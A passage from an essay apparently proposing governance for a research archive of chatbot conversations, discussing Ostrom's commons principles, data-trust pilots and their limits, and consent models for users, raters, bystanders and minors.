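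The seventh principle concerns recognition by governments, but an archive would also need recognition from companies. Ostrom notes that communities without official recognition have had to make almost all their decisions unanimously, because anyone who lost a vote could ask the authorities to overrule it. A company that supplied data voluntarily would have even more power, since it could stop depositing data if it disliked a decision. A voluntary archive therefore can't fully meet this principle.

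### A billion strangers

In 1435, 84 irrigators met at a monastery in Valencia to approve the rules for two canals. By contrast, more than a billion people now use chatbots, and almost none of them know one another.

The Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* points out that the people in Ostrom's cases, which she chose because they had lasted, expected their grandchildren to inherit the land and were not divided by large differences in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Online groups are scattered, often anonymous and unequally committed, so copying most of her principles directly would probably not be enough. Hess (2012) observed in *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons* that nobody had yet tested the principles of local commons on global ones.

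Ostrom answered that size and similarity help determine whether a group organises, while the principles help explain whether its institutions last. The distinction is reasonable, but chatbot users haven't organised yet and have no obvious place to discuss the data. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that simply letting people talk to one another led them to harvest less and earn more, contrary to what game theory predicted.

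Only a few hundred researchers and a handful of companies would be able to damage the archive through overuse, so a billion people wouldn't need to cooperate. Researchers in one field often know one another, care about their reputations and expect to need the data again, so Ostrom's principles fit them fairly well.

In Törbel, the farmers who made the rules also used the pasture and suffered if it failed. In an archive, researchers would use the data, but users would bear most of the privacy risk. Researchers could govern themselves successfully under rules that suited them but exposed everyone else to that risk. Users therefore need a vote and trustees with a legal duty to protect them. The most promising arrangement may be a trust for users and raters, within which researchers manage the data as a commons.

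Nested groups could bring some users and raters closer to the decisions. Spanish irrigators organised themselves at three or four levels, from small canals upwards. An archive might have groups for speakers of particular languages, for parents of teenage users or for raters employed by the same firm. A Welsh-speaking group would be more likely than a central office to notice that a turn of phrase revealed which village someone came from. It could ask for stricter protection of its members' chats, while the central body ran the secure environment and set minimum standards.

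Conversations are harder to divide among groups than canals, though. Someone in Nairobi may write in English about a relative in London, and several groups might claim that chat. Nesting also has the weakest support of the eight principles in the review by Cox and colleagues. Starting with raters from a single firm would be sensible because they already share instructions and working conditions.

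Some large online communities do govern themselves. Linåker and Runeson summarise a study which found that Wikipedia's community relies heavily on norms it has developed over time. Another study followed the community behind Drupal, a free program for building websites. As the community grew, it defined more formally who could contribute what and spread decisions among more people. OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, has nearly 5 million registered users, but members of a separate foundation help set its direction, according to the Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons*. The foundation can waive its fees for active contributors.

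These communities depend on people who chose to contribute. Most chatbot users never chose to join a data commons, and the few who volunteered to run one might care far more about privacy, or about AI, than everyone else. Random selection would reduce this problem. A panel of 200 randomly chosen users would have about a 98% chance of including someone from a group that made up 2% of users. Some people would decline, so the panel would need to pay its members and correct for groups that declined more often. It would also need the companies' help, because only they can contact a random sample of their users.

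## What happened when data trusts were tried?

A panel of users could advise an archive, but somebody would still need a legal duty to act for the people whose chats it held. English law has used trusts to create this kind of duty for almost 700 years. Over the past decade, governments, universities and a sister company of Google have tried to apply the idea to data, or at least used the name. Most of their projects produced only a design. The few that held data and let others use it mostly took a legal form other than a trust.

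### How a trust works

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, is the best-known argument for using legal trusts to govern data. It recounts how some crusaders transferred the title to their land before they left, and how the ordinary courts couldn't help them if they failed to get it back. A separate "court of equity" developed in 14th-century England to deal with such cases.

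In a trust, a settlor hands something to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary. A woman might transfer a house to her solicitor, who lets it and spends the rent on her grandchildren's education. The solicitor legally owns the house but can't live in it. Delacroix and Lawrence want the settlors of a data trust to be its beneficiaries too. Chatbot users, for example, would hand over their data rights to trustees, who would have to use those rights for the users' good.

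A trustee's fiduciary duty is much stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Trustees can charge for their work, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If the beneficiaries sue, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally and prudently. A court can also enforce the trust.

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a company can't owe its users this kind of loyalty while it also has to make money for its shareholders from those users' data. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed giving online companies tax and other incentives to accept fiduciary duties, provided the duties weren't too broad. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that such a company would be like a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. An AI company that set up a "trust" for its chat logs and appointed its own staff as trustees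 would face the same objection.

### Can anyone hold data in trust?

According to IFC Review, the lawyers who advised the Open Data Institute (ODI) on its pilot data trusts in 2019 concluded that the law doesn't treat data as property, so nobody can put it in a trust. English judges have long been reluctant to call information property. In a 1978 case, they refused to treat even the contents of an exam paper as property.

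The lawyers also saw a problem with the trustees' loyalty. Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* explains that the trustees of an ordinary trust have to act in the beneficiaries' interests. But a data-sharing project is usually meant to help the people who use the data too. The lawyers preferred contracts or a company. The ODI agreed that UK trust law was "inappropriate", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked on the pilots.

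Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the right held in a trust needn't be a right to a physical thing. People routinely put bank accounts in trust, though a bank account is only a claim against the bank. The GDPR gives people rights to obtain their data, to move it and sometimes to have it erased. A trustee could exercise those rights for thousands of people together.

This is a good answer to the property objection. A lawyer in Edwin Coe's *Key Takeaways Digital Assets Roundtable* says that "you cannot own data under English law, you can only control it", but this kind of trustee needs only control. The loyalty objection is also somewhat weaker if the settlors want researchers to have access, because they can write that into the trust's terms.

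Delacroix and Lawrence imagine many competing trusts. One might make its members' data freely available for medical research, another might try to earn as much as possible from it, and a third might refuse almost everyone access. People would choose a trust that suited them and could switch later. A trust could agree in advance to let medical researchers study its members' supermarket loyalty card records. Researchers would learn more about members' diets from these records than by asking them what they eat.

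The main weakness of data trusts is in the legal rights they rely on. When Delacroix and Lawrence were writing, the GDPR let people appoint a non-profit to bring complaints and court cases for them, but not to exercise their rights to obtain, move or erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence thought that changing this would take new legislation, and noted that the same difficulty would arise with a contract or company. The right to move data covers only what a person has provided, and the right to erase it has exceptions, including one for research. Delacroix and Lawrence also wanted computers to answer each other in milliseconds, but companies have a month to answer a request for a copy of someone's data.

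Even with better rights, trustees could get only what the law lets each user ask for, so they would have to bargain for the companies' training records. Their best leverage may be the setting that lets users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok stop the company from training on most of their chats. Trustees could ask their members to turn training off together unless the company opened its training records to researchers. But a trust with a million members would represent only about one in a thousand of the world's chatbot users, so companies might do without its members' chats.

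### From design to data

The table shows how far the main projects got.

| Project | Aim | Form | Dates | Did it hold data and let others use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI wildlife pilot | Share images and sound recordings to fight the illegal wildlife trade | Proposed trust between organisations | January–March 2019 | No; research and design only |
| ODI food waste pilot | Track food waste along supply chains | Proposed trust between businesses | January–March 2019 | No; research and design only |
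| ODI Greenwich pilot | Share city data on parking and heating | Proposed trust for local government data | January–March 2019 | No; research and design only |
| Urban Data Trust, Toronto | Control sensor data in a new district | Proposed non-profit, working through contracts | 2017–2020 | No; Sidewalk Labs abandoned the district |
| Brixham Data Trust | Give a fishing town more say over its data | Community trust | Announced March 2022 | No sharing reported by January 2023 |
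| Born in Scotland Data Trust | Govern data from a study of pregnancies and babies | University research project | Announced March 2022 | No sharing reported by July 2023 |
| General Practice Data Trust | Learn why patients opted out of sharing their records | Study of a possible charitable trust | Under way by January 2023 | No; research only |
| German data trustee projects | Test neutral intermediaries in research and industry | State-funded pilots | Evaluated over three years, to 2025 | The evaluation's summary doesn't say |
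| Worker Info Exchange | Use workers' data in their collective interest | Pooled access requests | Described as active in 2025 | It pools data and acts for the workers itself |
| Open Humans | Let people donate personal data to research | Online platform | Active in 2021 and 2025 | Yes |
| MIDATA | Let people share health data | Cooperative | Active in 2021 | Yes |
| Driver's Seat | Let gig drivers pool data about their work | Cooperative | Active in 2021 | Yes |
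| Device Analyzer | Collect phone-use records for research | App, with licences for researchers | Closed by 2025 | Yes |

The UK government paid for the Open Data Institute's pilots. In the wildlife pilot, the institute worked with WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, on two uses for shared data. Pictures could help train software to recognise illegal animal products at borders, and recordings from camera traps and acoustic sensors could help train a real-time alert system. The OECD describes the work as a research study with 18 stakeholders, including law enforcement, technology companies and conservation teams. When it ended, WILDLABS wanted to build the trust but still needed funding.

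When it announced the results, the Open Data Institute reported "huge demand" around the world to explore data trusts. But Tech Monitor reports that the food waste pilot couldn't find enough data holders with time to take part. An organisation's willingness to spend staff time on a data trust is better evidence of demand than its interest in the idea. Two years later, the Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) set out another design, covering everything from the trust's legal form to how to wind it up.

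In Greenwich, the Open Data Institute considered data on parking spaces and communal heating in a block of council housing. Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation, designed the trust's decision-making process. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* suggests that trusts may be most valuable when there are many data providers, many possible uses and different views about which uses are acceptable, conditions that fit chat logs much better than parking data.

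In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, Google's sister company, won the bid to redevelop Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. It proposed to fill the district with sensors that would record everything from traffic to energy use in people's homes. Anyone who wanted to collect data there would need a contract with the Urban Data Trust. People would learn about the sensors from signs, and anyone who objected would have to leave the area. Sidewalk pulled out after three years and blamed the economy. National Magazine's *Designing data trusts* reports that even the project's supporters thought the withdrawal had more to do with the plans for personal data.

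The lawyer Brad Limpert told the magazine that the trust had no clear beneficiaries or purpose. Lisa Austin and David Lie of the University of Toronto found a contradiction in the plan. Sidewalk wanted the trust to review how companies collected and used data, but it also wanted open access to the resulting data. Releasing that data could cause the same harms that justified the review. Sidewalk had also designed the body that was supposed to regulate it.

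Alison Paprica, a health policy researcher at the same university, thinks the main mistake was to involve the public too late. In her view, a large organisation can propose something legal that the people whose data it uses won't accept, and it can't work out on its own what they would accept. An AI company that wrote the rules for a chat archive and then asked users to comment would repeat Sidewalk's mistake.

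### Small towns, babies and a million opt-outs

The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme based at the University of Cambridge, tried to start with communities. It worked with Delacroix and had a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to ML@CL, a Cambridge machine learning group. Gardner (2022) announced its first two pilots, in Brixham and Scotland. Ten months later, the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) still described them by their aims of empowering the people of Brixham and building trustworthy infrastructure around the Scottish birth study. By July 2023, the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* listed an animation and an infographic for the Scottish project. These explain data trusts to young families, which may well be useful, but they don't test whether trustees can govern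 data.

The initiative's General Practice Data Trust project followed a public backlash over patient data. In May 2021, the authorities announced a new system for sharing family doctors' records in England that would treat everyone who didn't opt out as having consented. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* reports that more than a million people quickly opted out and that the authorities paused the programme. The pilot study investigated why people had opted out and whether a charitable trust could help.

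GPAI says the programme would have covered the records of 55 million people, so about 2% opted out. After the leak at UK Biobank, only about 0.04% of the participants it was contacting had withdrawn by late May 2026. The comparison is rough, because the patients were objecting to a plan and the UK Biobank participants were reacting to an accident, but the patients were roughly 50 times more likely to leave even though their records hadn't been leaked. A company that deposited its users' chats by default should probably expect a reaction closer to the patients', because its users wouldn't have volunteered either.

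Germany's research ministry funded projects to develop and test "data trustees", neutral intermediaries that help organisations exchange data, along with a three-year study. Technopolis' *Datentreuhänder als Schlüssel zum Datenteilen* (2025) presents the study's results. Organisations often hesitate to share data because they fear losing control of it, are unsure of the law or can't see what they would gain. The study concludes that data trustees can help if they earn trust, have clear legal rules and technical standards, and find a way to cover their costs.

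Those are large conditions to leave unresolved after three years, and the study's summary doesn't give the number of projects that exchanged data or the number that will continue without state money. A German data trustee is also meant to be neutral between the two sides, while a trustee in English law must take the beneficiaries' side. Neutrality may be enough for exchanges between factories, but chatbot users have much less power than the companies and would be better off with a trustee on their side.

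### Why did a few projects get further?

Worker Info Exchange comes closest to the trust that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed. Powar, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship*, explain that the organisation's founders had won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court. It helps workers request their data from companies, then pools the data they receive to act in their collective interest. People can therefore pool data rights to some extent without a new law.

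GPAI chose Driver's Seat, Open Humans and MIDATA as case studies in 2021 because they were already making data available for wider social benefit. In 2025, Powar and colleagues still described Open Humans as a working platform, with a portal for donors and researchers and tools for analysing the data. The evidence for the other two is five years old and doesn't show whether they still operate.

All four projects let people contribute data for a purpose they could easily understand, such as better working conditions or research into a disease they have. None needed a company to volunteer its own records. An archive could recruit chat donors in the same way, but not get the companies' training records. The projects' success is therefore weak evidence about whether an archive could get those records, which is the harder half of the proposal.

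These projects also had much weaker controls on researchers than a chat archive would need. Open Humans can decide which projects may use which datasets, but it relies on manual checks and legal agreements to control what researchers do with the data. Device Analyzer, an Android app that recorded how people used their phones, gave researchers the data under licence. According to the paper, one of whose authors helped to maintain Device Analyzer, hands-on data transfers and contracts between institutions limited how much sensitive data the project could share. It has since closed.

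Funding is a recurring problem. The pilots mostly assumed that a data trust would be non-profit, but Pinsent Masons' *Good governance can underpin a profit model for data trusts* points out that nobody had settled who would cover its long-run costs. The firm argues that a trust with a clear purpose and good governance could pay dividends to shareholders. That might work for data on parking spaces, but the shareholders of a chat archive would earn more if it approved more paying customers, whatever the chat users thought. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted trustees to avoid this conflict.

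Trustees have been hard to introduce. GPAI's 2021 study surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects or worked on related topics. Projects typically reported performing four or five of the six main functions of a data trust, but GPAI found a clear gap between theory and practice in the role of trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence had left open who would train and supervise trustees and who would pay for their insurance. Without insurance, a strict duty may be worth little to the victims of a leak, because the trustees may be unable to compensate them.

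Participation is also likely to be low. Delacroix and Lawrence expected that the first people to join a data trust would be those who already understood the risks, so trusts might empower the people who needed them least. They considered enrolling everyone in a default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warned that leaving would have to be very easy. The opt-outs from the family doctors' programme show that a default can fail badly when people don't trust the scheme.

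### A public trust for training data

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, two papers applied these ideas to AI. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national public trust to control the data companies need to train models. The trust would copy text and images from the internet, collect human feedback, and license the result to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money could support artists and other people whose work had gone into the models or whose jobs the models threatened.

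The argument for the proposed trust is about bargaining power. A single writer who withholds her work from a model developer changes nothing, but a trust that controls most of the useful data can set terms, including outside audits. The trust would also cover ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and paid raters could choose to contribute their judgments. Users could transfer their data voluntarily, or the government could order companies to hand it over.

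Several parts of this plan would be dangerous for private conversations. Developers would receive their own copies of the data because they couldn't train large models through a restricted interface, and the trust could punish a leak only after discovering it. A chat archive would instead have to make anyone using the data work inside a secure environment. Chan and colleagues chose to focus on commercial development, so the trust would also need separate rules for research.

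The proposal would also have to drop the revenue share, at least for chats. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could keep part of it to avoid depending on the government, but if licence fees funded the trust, trustees would have a reason to license more conversations. A fixed levy on AI companies would remove that incentive. The plan to publish data that makes models safer would need limits as well. For example, the trust could publish comparisons based on prompts raters wrote, but not a user's real conversation about self-harm.

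Compulsory transfer raises the most serious problem. Chan and colleagues worry that a government might pressure the trust into supplying data for an intelligence agency's model, and they want the trust to be as independent as a central bank. A trust that held a whole country's private chats could face enormous pressure. Leaving most chats with the companies and collecting only samples would give a government less reason to pressure it.

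One part of the proposal could also help an archive check whether a company has deposited all the feedback it used. Chan and colleagues wanted to check that developers trained only on the trust's data, and they suggest a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records the data used between each copy and the next. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the earlier copy with the recorded data, and sees whether the result matches the later copy closely enough.

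The same check could reveal missing feedback. If a company had trained a reward model on thumbs-up clicks that it didn't deposit, repeating the affected steps with the deposited data should produce a different model. If the missing clicks affected 5% of the steps and the archive checked 50 steps at random, it would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of checking at least one affected step. Checking a reward model this way should be fairly practical, because the model learns from a fixed set of records and costs much less to train than a full chatbot.

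Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no version of the method formally guarantees that a developer can't fake the evidence, and that the checker would need access to the model, which companies guard closely. They also expected model-generated data to reduce the trust's bargaining power, so they recommended setting up the trust early. Developers now use AI feedback heavily, so some of that power may already be gone.

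### Contributions to a digital commons

Huang and Siddarth proposed something closer to a research archive. Whenever a company released a model, it would submit usage data to a repository that protects privacy but is open to researchers. A body like NIST, the US standards agency, could run the repository. Companies would have to explain how they sampled the data, and outsiders would check it. Researchers could then compare products over time and study, for instance, their effects on jobs.

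Companies would also share high-quality datasets, such as labelled examples of harmful requests, with other developers. People who gave feedback could receive a stake in the model or a say in how the company governed it. Huang and Siddarth mention that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expressed interest in giving credits to people whose feedback improved ChatGPT.

For private conversations, "privacy-preserving but accessible" would need to be turned into specific rules. The proposal doesn't specify who could see individual chats, who would approve projects or how anyone would check results before researchers took them away. The timing of deposits would also have to change, because most conversations with a model happen after its release. Regular deposits would work better, with an extra one after an incident like ChatGPT's flattering update.

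Giving users a stake in the company seems unwise if they also oversee research on its products, since bad findings could lower the value of their shares. A vote on the archive's rules would give them influence without that conflict. Rewarding each piece of feedback could also encourage careless clicking, and researchers would then be studying the reward's effects as well as people's preferences.

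Neither proposal seems to have led to a working institution. In 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no initiative to build a data trust for training data. The workshop report *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) found that industry practice still didn't adequately address AI's effects on shared knowledge, and that laws were only starting to do so. Researchers' one-off partnerships with companies in 2026 fall well short of either proposal.

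Nvidia and OpenAI have published feedback datasets, the kind of contribution Huang and Siddarth wanted. But the companies chose what to release, and neither gave an outside body control over records of ordinary use.

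## Can users, raters and bystanders give meaningful consent?

An outside body that controlled records of ordinary AI conversations would hold things people typed for their own purposes, usually to get an answer. Their consent to research is meaningful only if they understand what will happen to the data and can refuse without losing something they need. Companies could easily ask their users, but they mostly rely on default settings. They could also ask paid raters, but a rater who fears losing work may not feel free to refuse. Almost nobody asks the people whom users discuss, such as a brother with an illness or a difficult boss.

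### What does leaving a setting on mean?

Companies that train on users' chats unless the user opts out might want to deposit chats in an archive on the same basis. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 28.9% knew that they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so. The 71% who didn't know had not decided to leave the setting on. Lack of awareness is only part of the explanation, because about three-quarters of the people who knew about the setting hadn't used it, and 74% of all participants were at most slightly concerned about training. Many users would probably agree if asked, which is a good reason for companies to ask them instead of relying on an opt-out.

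Design can also discourage people from refusing. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) cites several studies in which privacy controls were hard to find or use effectively.

A user who deliberately shares a chatbot conversation with a friend hasn't agreed to take part in a study. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini let users share a conversation by creating a link to it. Search engines indexed many of the linked pages, which few users seem to have expected. In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 of these conversations for *Chatbot Confessions* (2026).

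They also found that in longer conversations, 60% of the private disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. A user who consents before typing anything can't know what she will reveal, so an archive should ask afterwards and show her exactly what it would receive. WildChat asks beforehand. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), it asks users twice to agree to public release. That is far clearer than including them by default, yet some users still went on to type sensitive personal information.

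### What do people say they would accept?

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and 27% had used it for mental health support.

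Each participant then read 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The scenarios randomly varied seven features: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the type of conversation, whether anyone had asked or told the user about the sharing, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to the ratings, even when the purpose was to study the risks of AI to society. The researchers had expected people to worry more about an insurer or a big technology company than about a hospital.

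Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by only about 4 points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by only 2. Even in the baseline scenario, where a US hospital received the chats to improve people's experience of AI, with prior consent and both privacy protections, the estimated rating was 41, below the neutral point of 50. An archive therefore can't assume that a good cause and careful procedures will win most people over.

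People were more positive about joining a study than about handing over chats they already had. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026) asked 157 Americans whether they would join hypothetical studies that involved talking to a chatbot. Each person judged 12 of 864 possible designs, which varied in the topic, who ran the model, anonymity, how long researchers kept the data, whether it would improve the model, who else could reuse it, and whether researchers would ask again before reusing it. On average, respondents were willing to join 61.4% of the studies they judged.

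Anonymity had by far the strongest effect on willingness. Willingness also fell when researchers would neither announce later uses nor ask about them, but overall it did not clearly depend on whether they promised to inform people, let them opt out or wait for them to opt in. Telling people may still not be enough for everyone, because some participants wrote that they refused studies that gave them no say over later uses, which the average does not show. The consent arrangements mattered most when researchers would keep the data indefinitely, as an archive probably would.

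Fewer people agree to real requests for their chatbot conversations than to hypothetical ones. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 Swiss residents try a chatbot about upcoming referendums, then asked them to donate the conversation to train an open-source model. Of these participants, 91.7% agreed, but the donation was simulated and the researchers kept none of the chats. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a study that 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed, donating their real ChatGPT histories.

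These figures give only a rough measure of the gap, because the studies recruited different people and a few minutes of questions about a referendum reveal much less than a whole history. Some of the 2,884 may also have dropped out because exporting the file was a nuisance. Still, an archive that planned for 92% participation, or even 61%, would probably get less.

### Six ways to decide

An archive could ask for consent to one study at a time, ask once for consent to everything, or let someone else decide. The table compares the main consent models.

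| Model | What would a person be told? | What could they refuse? | What would withdrawal achieve after analysis or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The question, the team and the data for one study | That study | Very little, because the study is usually over |
| Broad consent | The general purpose, the rules and who approves studies | Joining the archive, or staying in it | It would keep the data out of later studies |
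| Tiered consent | A menu of data types and uses | Any item on the menu | It could end one use and leave others in place |
| Dynamic consent | Each new use, through an online account | Any new use, at any time | It would stop later uses, and the account would show past ones |
| Opt-out default | That the archive takes chats unless users object, if they see the notice | Everything, if they find the setting | It would stop new deposits, and remove old ones only if the rules promise this |
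| Collective decision | Who represents them and what the representatives decided | Nothing individually, unless the archive also lets people leave | Representatives could end a study or have a model deleted for everyone |

People understand most clearly what they are agreeing to when consent is specific, but specific consent rules out open-ended searches for patterns. Broad consent allows those searches, though people then have to agree to something vague.

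Tiered consent can reveal limits that a yes-or-no question would miss. In the Swiss experiment, 102 people saw a dashboard with tiered consent options. It didn't measurably change how many people donated, but 67.6% chose to allow only academic research and 59.8% wanted their data deleted once it had served its purpose. Most (73.5%) were willing to share full conversations. People who saw only a yes-or-no question probably had similar limits but couldn't state them.

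Dynamic consent goes further, but people may stop reading the messages. An archive could sensibly treat their silence as agreement to studies within the tiers they have already chosen, and as refusal of anything outside them.

Several long-running health studies leave some decisions to representatives. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance in biobanks?* (Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods, 2021) describes METADAC, a panel that decided who could use data from eight British studies. The panel could make decisions only when at least one of its two members who brought a participant's perspective was present. But most of its members were experts, and those two were not participants in any of the eight studies.

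Under every model, withdrawal does less than many people expect. Researchers can delete a chat they haven't used and leave it out of later work, but they can't remove a chat from a published average. Training is also hard to reverse. In the UK survey, 36% of participants wrongly believed that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their chats. Malki and colleagues explain that developers can't afford to retrain a large model for every deletion request, and that methods for making a model forget particular data didn't work reliably. An archive could honor withdrawals more fully if research models never left its secure environment. Most would be small, so staff could delete them or retrain them without the withdrawn chats.

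Some donors can't withdraw their chats after donating them. In the consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), researchers told donors that a donated ChatGPT history could not be deleted on request because the researchers would keep no record of whose it was. The form also allowed use in future research. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers promised donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that they could withdraw and that nobody would publish their raw conversations. But the researchers published topic labels for each conversation, with the donor's age, gender and country, and nobody can retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

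### Blood samples from the Grand Canyon

The best-known failure of broad consent involved the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon. More than half of the adults had type 2 diabetes, and in 1989 members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to help find out why. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native), researchers collected blood from about 400 people between 1990 and 1994. The donors signed a form that allowed research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but they believed they were contributing only to diabetes research.

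The researchers didn't find the genetic link they were looking for. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned this by chance at a student's dissertation presentation. The tribe sued in 2004. In the 2010 settlement, it received money and got the samples back, as *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* recounts.

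Accounts differ on some important details. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* gives lower donor numbers (about 100 in 1990 and 130 afterwards), disputes that the researchers obtained written informed consent, and says the tribal council had authorised only diabetes research. But the accounts agree that the form's wording was much broader than what people thought they were agreeing to.

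Schizophrenia is arguably a "behavioral/medical disorder", so a lawyer could defend that study by citing the consent form, but migration is much harder to fit under those words. The migration research also affected people who had given no blood, because it traced the tribe's ancestors to Asia, and the Havasupai believe their people were created in the canyon. Removing names would not have prevented this. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* argues more generally that research on genetic samples can stigmatise a group even if nobody can identify its members.

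"AI safety research" could be interpreted as loosely as "behavioral/medical disorders". A user might expect a study of dangerous advice and later find that researchers had used her chats to compare how religious groups respond to flattery. An archive that used broad consent would need to list the uses it ruled out, publish every approved study in plain language, and ask for consent again before going beyond the original purpose. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of guidelines, warns that consent to unspecified "future research" leaves researchers to decide what that covers.

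### A chat about somebody else's illness

A user's consent does not cover other people whose information the user discloses, a problem privacy researchers call interdependent privacy. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found identifiable details about other people in WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for searching collections of chat logs, describes a user who apparently worked for an immigration firm and had typed in sensitive information about clients who had not consented.

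Suppose Rosa asks a chatbot how to help her brother with his bipolar disorder, and she gives his name, Daniel. She later donates the chat. A team wants to study whether the chatbot agrees with carers' mistaken beliefs about medication.

| Model | Does Rosa's side of the consent allow it? |
|---|---|
| Specific consent | Only if this is the study she agreed to |
| Broad consent | Yes, if the published purpose covers it |
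| Tiered consent | Only if she allowed the use of health chats and chats about other people |
| Dynamic consent | Yes, if she accepts this study or has already accepted others like it |
| Opt-out default | No; if she had merely left a setting on, she would not have made a choice about something this sensitive |
| Collective decision | Yes, if the representatives approve, because she chose to donate |

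None of these answers resolves Daniel's case. The archive could ask for his consent, but the request would reveal that Rosa had discussed his illness with a chatbot. It could reject every chat about another person, but researchers would then lose most conversations about family and relationships, where flattery may be especially harmful.

A reasonable rule would let the team use the chat if Rosa's consent covers the study, staff have removed Daniel's name and other identifying details, and a panel that includes someone to speak for bystanders has approved it. The team should not quote the chat or try to learn anything about Daniel. If a friend could still recognise him from the remaining details, the archive should leave the chat out, even if Rosa has consented. These conditions should apply under all six models.

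Daniel should also be able to object, but his right would be weak in practice. He may never learn that the chat exists, and once staff have removed his name, they can't use it to find the chat. He would need Rosa's help or a search of the company's original copy.

### When refusing could cost you work

Raters' judgments are usually less intimate than chats, but they can reveal raters' political views and how quickly and carefully they work. An employer that could identify its raters in an archive might use the records to decide which ones to dismiss.

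Academic studies can offer participants more freedom than a job usually does. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), researchers paid people above the minimum wage to talk to chatbots and told them they could stop at any time "without adverse consequences". A rater who depends on one contractor for income may doubt such a promise.

Paid participants can also agree to something without realising what it covers. Researchers later invited the 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to upload records of their paid tasks on Prolific. The consent form said the researchers might "connect your responses to prior research records", but it didn't name the ChatGPT histories. A university ethics board approved the study, and the participants consented. But a worker could easily have read the form without guessing that researchers would compare her chats with her paid work, which might show that she had used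 ChatGPT to do some of it.

Raters should therefore be able to accept the job without agreeing to the research. The archive could ask for their consent itself, after the firm has paid them, and never tell the firm who refused. Representatives elected by the raters could negotiate the terms for all of them, such as which background questions to ask and how to stop employers from identifying people. That would help raters who are afraid to object alone.

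Refusals could leave gaps in the record of what trained a model, which would make it harder to check whether a company had deposited everything. One compromise would let raters withhold their background, their written reasons and the ID that links their judgments. The archive would still keep each choice of one answer over another, since a single choice reveals very little about anybody.

### Children and people in crisis

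Young children can't consent for themselves, and institutions that don't ask their parents can lose everything they have collected. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the legal scholar Hank Greely describes how Texas kept about 5 million blood spots from newborn screening, and the FBI used some of them in forensic research without the parents' knowledge. After a lawsuit, the state began to require parents' informed consent for research and burned the collection.

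Consent is harder to arrange for teenagers, because some talk to a chatbot about things they can't tell their parents. Asking the parents for permission could expose what the teenager wanted to hide. But if an archive excluded all minors, researchers could miss cases like Adam Raine's. The archive could accept a teenager's chats only when both the teenager and a parent agree, ask the teenager again at 18, and otherwise rely on totals that companies calculate without releasing conversations. Teenagers could help set those rules. The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which follows families in the west of England, set up a teenage advisory panel in 2006, when its child participants were 15.

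An adult in crisis may be able to consent, but the middle of the conversation is a bad time to ask. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 Character.AI users donated their chats after a chance to remove sensitive parts. People with lower well-being and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate. They may have had good reasons, such as wanting to help others, so an archive shouldn't reject their consent. It should wait a few weeks, show them the chat again and let them decide when they are calmer.

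### Can good governance make up for thin consent?

Milne and colleagues argue that individual consent can't do everything people expect of it. Nobody can foresee every future use of a large collection, the people involved have conflicting interests, and leaving data unused can also do harm. Trustees who turn down bad studies might protect a user better than a consent form she never read. The public seems to value such oversight. In British Columbia, 25 people who spent two weekends designing rules for a biobank strongly agreed that it needed a governing body independent of its funders and researchers.

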